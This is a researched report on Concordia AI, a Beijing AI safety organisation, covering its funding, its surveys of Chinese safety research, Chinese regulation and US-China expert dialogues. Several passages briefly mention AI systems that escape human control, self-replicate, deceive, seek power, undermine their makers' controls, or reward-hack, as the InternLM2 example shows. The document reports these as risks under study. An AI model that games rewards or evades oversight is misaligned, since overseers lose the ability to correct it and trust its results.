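# Concordia AI and the Chinese AI safety community

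## What Concordia AI is, who founded it and who pays for it

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on the safety and governance of advanced artificial intelligence. Brian Tse founded it and is its chief executive. Its staff advise on AI risk and policy in China, help technical safety research grow there, bring Chinese and foreign experts together and, more recently, test AI models for dangerous abilities. Much of what it publishes explains Chinese research and regulation in English for people who cannot read the originals. Readers who rely on its account of Chinese companies will therefore want to know whether those companies pay it or have other ties to it.

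Concordia AI released a new edition of its survey of the Chinese AI safety field on 14 July 2026 and, five days later, the second version of a platform that tracks the risks of leading models, according to the archive of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Tse's team launched the platform in Shanghai at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, China's yearly AI industry gathering, where it also held a forum on safety. In October, Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees the international work, briefed technical staff at OpenAI in San Francisco on China's approach to AI safety. The trip also included visits to technology companies in New York and Washington, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), which summarises a Politico article. Ng said that the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United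 States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks.

### Brian Tse and Concordia Consulting

Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI, according to *Brian TSE* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). He later became a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that American technology companies set up to agree on good practice, and he sat on the programme committees of safety workshops at academic AI conferences. He is a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation with American and British arms, and he co-edited a book on AI governance for Tongji University Press in Shanghai.

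*Brian Tse*, an undated GovAI profile, describes his early work. Tse wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of its principles for developing highly capable AI. He also presented research on international cooperation at DeepMind and was advising several AI authors on how to publish in China. His organisation still does this kind of go-between work.

The GovAI profile calls that organisation Concordia Consulting, its earlier name. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), the spring 2024 edition of the survey, uses the name Concordia AI, so the change came no later than May 2024. The founding is harder to date. The earliest dated event in the survey's list of achievements is a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment, which Concordia AI co-hosted in June 2023 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The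 organisation had presumably existed for some time before it could co-host an event of that length there.

Ng has the fullest public biography of Tse's colleagues. She previously worked with Wang Jisi, an international relations scholar at Peking University, according to *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). She also helped write the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which some thirty countries backed. Jason Zhou was the first author of the 2024 survey, and Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad wrote most of the newsletter's briefs in 2026. Zhou, Ng and Tse thank "the entire Concordia AI team" and outside affiliates who reviewed their drafts, but they give no headcount.

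### What a certified social enterprise is

Concordia AI describes itself as a certified social enterprise and, as of 2024, the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. Chinese law has no separate legal form for social enterprises. They are usually ordinary companies that register with the market regulator and then apply for a certificate from an industry body or a city scheme. Certifiers look for a social mission and earned income, and often for a limit on the profits owners can take out.

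A charity in China, by contrast, registers with the civil affairs authorities, may not distribute profits, and must regularly publish its accounts. A state think tank answers to a ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), for example, which does a good deal of work on AI standards, is a public institution under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Concordia AI does not answer to a ministry. It can sell advice, as a company does, and its social enterprise certificate is evidence of its purpose. But certification is not an audit, and it does not require a social enterprise to publish its accounts as a charity must. The Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls the organisation a startup, which may be closer to how it operates from day to day.

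### Frontier AI, its risks and the word 安全

Concordia AI focuses on frontier AI, a subject it took from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The term covers the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Zhou, Ng and Tse classify AI systems by generality and potential harm. They count as frontier AI both highly capable general models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in 2024, and narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. They exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, because it is narrow and harmless, and GPT-3 because it was by then too weak. Because the frontier keeps moving, the general models they listed in 2024 are now far behind it.

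Most of the organisation's work concerns two kinds of danger. Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to do serious harm, such as mounting a cyberattack or making a biological or chemical weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it, which can happen without a malicious user. The two also call for different remedies, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps prevent misuse but may do nothing about loss of control. Public debate often leaves the term "loss of control" vague. In a March 2024 poll by the state-backed news outlet The Paper, 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control, but Zhou, Ng and Tse point out that it is unclear what the phrase meant in the poll.

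Both dangers are harder to manage in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off an abusive user or withdraw the model, but it can do neither once the weights are public. *Beyond the binary*, a paper from the European think tank CFG, warns that others can also retrain such a model to get round its safeguards. This matters particularly for China because several of its leading developers release their weights. American companies use Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi; Maxwell mentions, for example, that Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen. The safeguards that Chinese developers build in or omit therefore affect people well outside China.

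The Chinese term 人工智能安全 can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security", because 安全 covers both. Zhou, Ng and Tse use "AI safety" for protection against broad harm from AI systems, through accident or misuse, and "AI security" for the protection of AI systems against attack and compromise. They study AI safety and leave out matters such as the theft of model weights or the physical protection of data centres. Where a Chinese text could mean either, they write "AI safety/security". Some topics, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, belong to both.

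The choice between "safety" and "security" changes the meaning of a sentence from the Communist Party's Third Plenum of July 2024, the meeting that set China's domestic agenda for the following years. The Chinese phrase is 建立人工智能安全监管制度. If 安全 is translated as "security", the phrase calls for supervision of AI security, which suggests hackers, data leaks and perhaps state control of information. If it is translated as "safety", the phrase calls for oversight of the harm that AI itself might do. The official English version has "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* highlights this wording in its review of 2024, because translators of some earlier documents had chosen "security". The new wording is some evidence of a shift in emphasis, but it is weaker than it looks, because the Chinese word did not change and comes just after 网络安全, the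 standard term for cybersecurity, in the same sentence.

安全 can also refer to what Chinese regulators and companies call "content security", which means keeping prohibited or harmful material, including politically sensitive material, out of a model's output. A company that promises 安全 may mainly mean this. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, therefore urges caution about the belief that China worries about the same risks as the West. It finds this belief in a post by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Its example of "imagined convergence" is a pledge on 人工智能安全 that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed.

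### Three lines of work and their first results

By 2024 Concordia AI aimed to advise on AI safety and governance within China, build up technical safety research there, and promote international cooperation. To promote cooperation, Tse attended the Bletchley summit and the team started its English newsletter, which had over 700 subscribers by May 2024.

Apart from the Beijing forum, Concordia AI's main result in field-building was an AI Safety and Alignment Fellowship. ("Alignment" means making an AI system's aims match what people intend.) Zhou, Ng and Tse call it the first programme of its kind in China. They refer readers to the organisation's 2023 annual review for details and do not say how many fellows it had or what became of them, so its effect is hard to judge from their account. Concordia AI also co-authored *Responsible Open-Sourcing of Foundation Models*, a report on releasing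 the large general models that developers use to build other applications. It returned to the subject in September 2026, when Wagner wrote a long piece for the newsletter on whether it is safe for China to open-source its best models.

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China selected Concordia AI as deputy chief expert of its committee on safety governance, which is the best indication of the organisation's standing in China. The alliance is an industry body that four central government departments oversee, and it works closely with CAICT. It announced the committee in September 2023. By spring 2024 the committee had published a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI models, which dealt mostly with content security and data security. The benchmark also had questions on two aspects of what the committee called AI "consciousness", namely whether a model appeals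 for rights and whether it shows "anti-humanity tendencies". The committee was also preparing a standard for the safety of coding models and a framework for risk management, and was exploring a project on alignment.

The committee's Chinese name, 安全治理委员会, includes 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security". Zhou, Ng and Tse translate the name once as "Safety and Security Governance Committee" and once with "Safety" alone. The title of deputy chief expert suggests an advisory role with no binding power, but it gives a small private organisation a place in a body where companies and officials work out what Chinese standards will require.

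### Money and conflicts of interest

The fullest statement about funding is a short disclosure at the end of the 2024 survey. Zhou, Ng and Tse write that Concordia AI is independent, is "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political group", and has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore.

The disclosure does not name the companies or specify whether any of them develops AI models, how much they pay, or what share of income the fees make up. It also does not mention private donors or foundations, which pay for much of the AI safety research in the United States and Britain. A foundation is neither a government nor a political group, so the statement would be true with or without such money. Funding is unclear across the Chinese field as a whole. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026)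 points out that broad donation figures do not show how much reaches independent researchers.

Concordia AI may be taking fees from the kind of companies whose safety practices it describes publicly, which would be a conflict of interest. Tse has advised some of the world's leading AI firms, according to the Bush China Foundation's biography, which doesn't name them. When the survey appeared, the most a client could have gained from favorable treatment was a flattering paragraph. Concordia AI now also tests models and publishes their scores, so a client could gain more from leniency.

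Zhou, Ng and Tse raise the problem themselves. They reply that the findings result from objective analysis, that advisory work gives them unusual access to information, and that no financial engagement with these companies was related to producing the report. The last point is the most definite, but it addresses only the possibility that a company paid for a favourable report. An adviser who hopes to keep a client has a reason to criticise it gently, even when the client is paying for other work.

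The text of the survey is better evidence than the assurance, because it criticizes companies by name. The survey found that Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, had disclosed some work against toxic content but no testing for frontier risks. It also said that DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model lacked concrete safety measures. An executive of Ant Group, the financial technology company, had said that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics, a figure the survey called difficult to verify. This does not rule out gentler treatment of some unnamed client, but the survey does not read like the work of people who are afraid to offend the industry.

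The survey discloses Concordia AI's role in the industry alliance less clearly than its financial ties. It judges the alliance's safety committee to be the most active part of the alliance on frontier safety, and Concordia AI holds a post on that committee. The survey mentions the post in a list of achievements near the end, but not beside this judgement, and its conflict-of-interest statement refers only in general terms to forums, lectures and policy advice. The judgement may well be right, and the survey openly states that the committee's benchmark is mostly about content and data security, but it should have mentioned the post alongside the judgement.

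Chinese law is the remaining constraint. An organisation registered in Beijing needs the authorities' permission to operate, and would put that permission at risk by openly criticising central policy. That is a reason to look for omissions in Concordia AI's publications, though it is not evidence that officials have altered any of them. For example, the survey by Zhou, Ng and Tse excludes lethal autonomous weapons because it covers only non-military risks. Plenty of Western safety organisations draw the same line, so the choice may not be political, but the omission shouldn't reassure readers about military AI. The commercial conflict would be much easier to settle, because Concordia AI could publish a list of its clients for readers to compare with the companies in its reports and tests.

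## The State of AI Safety in China reports and the dispute over their picture

Concordia AI published the first edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, and Tse shared it with other delegates there. His team then briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution and the Tony Blair Institute. When people at Western laboratories and think tanks quote figures for Chinese safety research, the figures may well come from this series, so it matters how Concordia AI produces them.

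The second edition came out on 14 May 2024, the day American and Chinese officials were due to open talks on AI in Geneva. In the seven months since the first, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration and legal scholars had published two drafts of a national AI law. Their proposals included licences for some risky models and special oversight of foundation models above an unspecified size. The government issued no new binding rules on frontier AI and kept using its system of security reviews and registration, under which companies had registered at least 117 generative AI products since August 2023.

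Zhou, Ng and Tse were much more positive about the researchers than about the leadership. Technical work had become more relevant to frontier risks, with new papers on whether models seek power and on misuse in biology and chemistry. The country's leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger 安全, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". When Premier Li Qiang visited AI laboratories that spring, the only public sign of frontier safety was a brief mention on a slide from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

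### How the 2024 edition counts papers and groups

To measure research, the team collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. Each paper had to deal with safety and study a frontier model. This rule kept the dataset clearly defined but left out many safety papers on smaller models. Zhou, Ng and Tse found very little work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, partly because their rule excluded the small models that much of that work uses.

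The senior researchers who guided a project are usually listed last on machine learning papers, so the team labelled the last two or three people on each paper "anchor authors". The team then counted a group as a "key research group" if at least one member had been an anchor author on three or more papers in the dataset.

The October 2023 list had 13 groups. Five dropped off because they had published too little relevant work since then. Two of the remaining groups, both at Tsinghua University, became one entry because Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both. Four new groups brought the total to 11: ByteDance's Responsible AI team, the Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab at Peking University, the AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Tsinghua's Natural Language Processing Lab.

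The number of key groups listed fell from 13 to 11, while the number of papers rose from about six a month to nearly 15 over the same period. The list got shorter because the threshold rose to three papers in a year, from a much lower one in the first edition. The merger also removed a name from the list, but no researchers. A group with two papers adds to the monthly figure but doesn't qualify as a key group, so the field can grow considerably through smaller contributors without the list getting longer. Because the two lists follow different rules, the fall from 13 to 11 can't show a trend in either direction.

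Publishing three papers doesn't show that a group's work is good, so the team also looked at the anchor authors' honours. Eight of the 11 groups had someone with a best-paper award or nomination at a leading conference, or a place on a Stanford list of the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. Zhou, Ng and Tse inferred that these groups' future safety work would probably be good. The inference is weak, because a prize for earlier work in computer vision, for example, is little evidence of the quality of a later paper on deceptive models. They concede that such measures are incomplete and lag behind the research.

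### The 2026 edition

The 2024 edition was a deck of 107 slides with a linked database. Concordia AI added an interactive companion website for the July 2026 edition.

According to EconoTimes, Concordia AI counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and identified 28 key research groups. The April 2026 count is nearly 60% higher than the June 2025 count and almost four times the monthly average of early 2024.

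Some of this growth probably comes from how it was measured. The 2026 figures are for single months, and the output of machine-learning papers varies with conference deadlines, whereas the 2024 figures were averages over six or seven months. Groups also reach the three-paper threshold more easily as everyone publishes more, so if the rule stayed the same, the rise from 11 groups to 28 partly reflects the rise in papers. More important, AI research overall has grown since 2024, and language models have made papers quicker to write. A count of safety papers alone doesn't show whether Chinese researchers now give safety a larger share of their effort. I would still be surprised if a fourfold rise were all noise.

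Companies and regulators had also changed their practices by autumn 2026. ByteDance had set up a safety department, the makers of GLM-5.3 had released it in stages, and Moonshot AI had curbed the use of Kimi for cyber offence. In September, China's AI regulator flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks.

These developments all come from headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which covers the time between editions. It began as a fortnightly newsletter, published one long issue for the first three months of 2025, and appeared about twice a month in autumn 2026. Its writers usually describe a document and then give their own reading under a separate heading, "Implications", which helps readers who can't check the Chinese text. They also report unwelcome findings. *AI Safety in China #24* covers a report in which a major state-affiliated think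 tank accepted that loss of control is a risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

### Universities, laboratories and companies

Twenty of the 28 key groups in the 2026 edition are at universities. In 2024, the leading ones were at Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, and most of the listed groups worked in Beijing or Shanghai. Yang Yaodong at Peking University studies how a weaker model might correct a stronger one, which is relevant to whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

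Funding helps to explain why universities dominate. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, summarised by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argues that independent safety researchers in China have almost no philanthropic funding and few full-time jobs to apply for. Foreign nonprofits can't easily fill the gap, because Chinese law requires them to register an office or work through a Chinese partner. A researcher who wants to work on safety therefore does best to join an existing institution.

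The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory stands out among those institutions because its researchers co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in the 2026 count. Its earlier work includes SALAD-Bench, a benchmark with more than 200 questions on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and FLAMES, which tests models for harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. Concordia AI, which did the count, is also the laboratory's partner in the 2025 risk framework, though that doesn't make the count wrong.

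BAAI matters more as a meeting place, through its yearly conference. Its founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, is one of several prominent figures who want companies to devote a minimum share of staff or money to safety. They suggested a minimum between 10% and 20%.

The community is weakest inside companies. ByteDance's team made the 2024 list, but Zhou, Ng and Tse note that researchers based in the United States did the relevant work. Microsoft Research Asia, also on the list, belongs to an American company. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They run a Chinese safety community and were looking for donations and partners, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But they also teach employees of these companies, which puts them in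 a position to know.

### Think tanks, TC260 and its frameworks

In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on the report, Ng sorts Chinese policy into layers that range from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Most of what Chinese state bodies have written about frontier risks is in the less binding layers.

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, warned in November 2023 that losing control of large models could be catastrophic. It also tests models, and it invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. An invitation works well for willing companies, but it gives CAICT no power over developers that decline.

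TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity, writes the standards under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration of China. In February 2024 it finalised requirements for generative AI that gave content compliance priority over long-term risks. Developers had to test at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96% of the samples had to comply with the content rules. The document also listed deception, self-replication and biological weapons as long-term risks, but it included no concrete measures against them.

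TC260 has dealt with such risks more fully in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance. Version 1.0 appeared in September 2024 and sorted risks into those that arise within AI systems and those that arise from their use. Version 2.0 followed a year later and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Version 3.0 came out in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington. Lee (2026), in the otherwise sceptical essay *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, acknowledges that this version recognises both loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

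In 2026 the committee also set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise one another's test results. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, one of the group's four vice-chairs is from CAICT, and the others are from the national computer emergency centre, a research institute of the police ministry and a security evaluation centre. As chair, Zhou gives frontier safety an advocate inside the standards system, while most of the vice-chairs come from institutions that deal with network security.

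The committee's work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, has the same mixture. A report on agents proposes eight new standards and mostly concerns data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about losing control.

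It is unclear how closely companies follow such documents. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the finalised national standard as translated by the American think tank CSET, includes a note expressing doubt about whether the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry.

### CnAISDA

Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that they presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is a network whose members, such as Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, keep their own staff and do their own research, whereas the British institute is a government body with its own testers. The association gives foreign experts a single point of contact for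 several institutions, but it can't require a company to hand over a model before release. The Cyberspace Administration, which oversees security assessments and registration, has far more power over developers.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, judged that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to join global discussions. It also thought the association's international safety work might conflict with a domestic agenda that puts growth first, and proposed that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) as an early test of how seriously the leadership took safety. The results were mixed. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, and companies renewed their domestic safety pledge under its name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. But DeepSeek, which had signed the first pledge, was missing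 from the second. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that none of the Chinese companies that signed international commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too.

### Tse's article and its critics

American debates about AI often center on the argument that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) questions this argument. Tse's *Op-Ed*, published in *Time* in 2025, disputed the similar claim that China doesn't care about AI safety and that America therefore needn't either.

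He offered several kinds of evidence. Xi had chaired a Politburo study session in April 2025 and warned of "unprecedented" risks. The national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators required safety assessments before a generative AI product could launch and had recently removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years, and its output of frontier safety papers had more than doubled in a year.

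Critics mainly object that much of this concerns political control. Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank concerned with American competitiveness, points to a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen named six categories of AI risk, starting with political security, in particular fabricated videos and automated accounts that could stir up unrest. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further and calls parts of the state's approach "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies.

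This objection most weakens Tse's evidence from regulation. A regulator can remove a product because it lacks a registration or produces banned content, so we can learn almost nothing about loss of control from the 3,500 removals. The number of standards has the same weakness, since Concordia AI's own 2024 edition found that the new standards were mainly about content. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the concerns still included data leaks and hallucinations in July 2026, when the authorities began to build a safety benchmark for AI models.

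The objection hardly applies to the papers, because Concordia AI counts work on frontier models and sorts it by research topic. Here Lee objects instead that the people who study frontier risks appear to have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. That seems right, and CnAISDA's lack of powers is a good example. But this concerns who prevails in Beijing, and Tse needs only to show that China isn't indifferent. The latest TC260 framework is better evidence for that than anything he could cite in 2025.

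The critics' case is strongest on company disclosure. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that matched the specific model, and nine had one at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases.

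The percentage gives a model from 2021, when hardly anyone published such tests, the same weight as one from 2026, and it comes without an equivalent figure for American companies. Developers may also test in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does, but outsiders can't rely on tests they don't see. Even so, nine results at launch in more than five years is a very poor record.

Concordia AI had already conceded much of this. In 2024 Zhou, Ng and Tse called companies' internal ethics and governance "largely a black box". They even faulted Shanghai AI Laboratory, which said it had made its InternLM2 model less prone to reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted) but did not show in its technical report how it had measured the improvement. So the SemiAnalysis count doesn't contradict the reports, but it does make the title of Tse's article, "China Is Taking AI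 Safety Seriously", too broad, because "China" includes companies as well as scientists and officials.

China might take safety seriously and still refuse to slow down. Tse quotes Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, who said at Davos that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence, which presents safety as a means to speed. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated approach to slowing frontier development, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", Lee reports. Tse and Ng discussed the possibility of an internationally coordinated slowdown on their American trip a few weeks later, according to Maxwell, but neither speaks for the Chinese government.

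## Summits, conferences and unofficial talks between Chinese and foreign experts

Concordia AI held a full-day forum at BAAI's conference in June 2023, five months before the first government summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Tse attended the summit as an outside expert. Wu Zhaohui, then China's vice-minister of science and technology, told its opening plenary that AI must remain under human control. In December, Concordia AI chaired a session on frontier safety at a conference run by Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Concordia AI (2023) called the conference arguably the most significant on AI governance in China.

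Tse had a larger part in the Seoul summit in May 2024, where Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations present and he spoke in the ministers' session. He argued that because nobody could predict how fast AI would improve, governments should take precautions and agree on international "red lines", meaning risks that no country should tolerate. He suggested starting with the Bletchley Declaration and five red lines that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others had agreed in Beijing, including deception and self-replication. Under his proposal, testers in every country that builds frontier AI would watch for early signs that a model was nearing a line. If a model crossed a threshold, governments would follow a pre-agreed response, such as requiring more safety research and human oversight until its developers could show that it was safe. In the speech,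 which Concordia AI published, Tse did not say who would decide that a model had crossed a line, or what would happen to a country that carried on regardless.

The ministers were discussing the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which covered the misuse of biology. Tse also made the much smaller request that the report cover the misuse of chemistry. The full report of January 2025 has a section on biological and chemical attacks. This is the closest match between a Concordia AI request and a later international text, though other reviewers may well have asked for the same thing.

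Concordia AI's part in the next two summits is less well documented. The first was in Paris in February 2025, where CnAISDA made its debut, and the second was in India a year later.

### The forums at WAIC

By then Concordia AI was regularly hosting its own forum at WAIC in Shanghai. A deputy secretary-general of the city government opened the first one, on 5 July 2024, and Zhou Bowen closed it. According to Concordia AI (2024), a panel of Chinese and American researchers agreed that existing alignment methods could not ensure that models were safe. Yang Yaodong stressed the risk of models that copy or improve themselves, while Dawn Song of Berkeley wanted early detection of AI agents that start to seek power as a means to some other goal. Speakers disagreed about how much of AI research and development should go to safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, proposed 10%, and the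 legal scholar Ji Weidong proposed a third.

In 2025 Concordia AI held another public forum and co-hosted a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. Its partners included the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes. AI safety and governance had a more prominent place on that year's conference programme, though by Concordia AI's count the number of forums on the subject rose only from 15 to 16.

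Xi Jinping attended WAIC for the first time in July 2026. Speakers at Concordia AI's Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum that month included Bengio, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises China's State Council. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under Joe Biden, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, also spoke. They discussed open weights, global governance and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Concordia AI published its takeaways on 11 August.

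In Shanghai that week, heads of Chinese laboratories said that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing open-weight models, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of field notes for the Asia Society (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). But Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported the same month that officials were considering export restrictions on advanced models. Alvin Wang Graylin saw three possible explanations: the laboratories did not know, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general ban on open weights. The third looks most likely in hindsight, since Concordia AI concluded in October that China's new AI export controls were not the end of open-weight models.

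A year earlier, Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned on the conference's main stage that an AI system in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". But the laboratories do not seem to have taken this up. In 2026 Graylin found loss of control largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. He thought Chinese officials would be more receptive to proposals about criminals and terrorists than to proposals about runaway AI. Tse told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. CnAISDA chose frontier AI and critical infrastructure as the subject of a closed evening dialogue on 18 July (Tsinghua AIIG, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, 2026).

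### What unofficial talks can do

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 talks include only people outside government, such as scientists and retired officials, while Track 1.5 talks add serving officials, who usually speak in a personal capacity. Many Track 2 and Track 1.5 meetings, including the 2025 crisis workshop, follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Participants also cannot commit their governments to anything. These conditions let scientists admit that a safeguard fails and officials try out ideas that no minister has approved.

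The official US-China talks in Geneva in May 2024 suffered from a lack of such preparation. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, whereas the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Two months later, at Concordia AI's forum, Xue Lan and Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, acknowledged that the two governments might have expected different things, and both recommended talks between experts outside official channels. The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* counted only eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, and only two of them were mainly about frontier safety.

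The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, started in October 2023. Its meetings have taken place in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Three of them took place during the two years when Washington and Beijing held no formal talks on AI risks. At each meeting, participants try to agree on a statement that scientists from both sides will sign. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for verifiable red lines and warned that some systems could already undermine their makers' controls. In London in April 2026, they focused on misuse and warned that attackers with little technical skill might have some of the cyber capabilities of states within a year.

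Concordia AI's documented role in IDAIS is modest, and the series is not its project. Tse took part in the Shanghai meeting and signed its statement, and he had already used the Beijing red lines in his Seoul speech. The Safe AI Forum and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the Shanghai meeting, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The Safe AI Forum co-hosted the London meeting with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

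Senior scientists can also meet officials whom campaigners cannot. Around the time of the 2025 meeting, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety with Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. Concordia AI thinks Hinton likely raised loss of control, but the official summaries do not list the risks the two men discussed.

### Joint writing

Ng worked on the interim report that ministers discussed in Seoul, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again lists her as a contributor. This gives Concordia AI a say in a text that governments and think tanks in both countries use, though she is one of many contributors. Tse co-authored *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in February 2026. He also sits on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), alongside Bengio, Xue Lan, Yao and Zhou Bowen.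 That document accompanied a scientific exchange in May, and its contributors speak only for themselves.

Singapore is a useful place for these talks because Chinese and Western experts can both travel there easily. Concordia AI has studied Singapore's AI safety field and held an event there, *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* (2026), with support from the regulator IMDA.

### The official dialogue of 2026

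Governments returned to the subject slowly. When Xi met Trump in South Korea in autumn 2025, he spoke of "good prospects for cooperation" on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* pointed out that the American side did not acknowledge discussing it. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental AI dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said it would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, but the Chinese announcement gave no agenda.

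Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) welcomed the end of a two-year freeze and warned that the results would depend partly on the agenda and participants. Its main value to foreign readers was its summary of Chinese opinion. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed narrow projects, such as parallel exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wanted both sides to share incident reports and testing methods but insisted that China would not submit to risk assessments designed by America alone. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wanted to build on the two countries' 2024 understanding that humans must control nuclear weapons.

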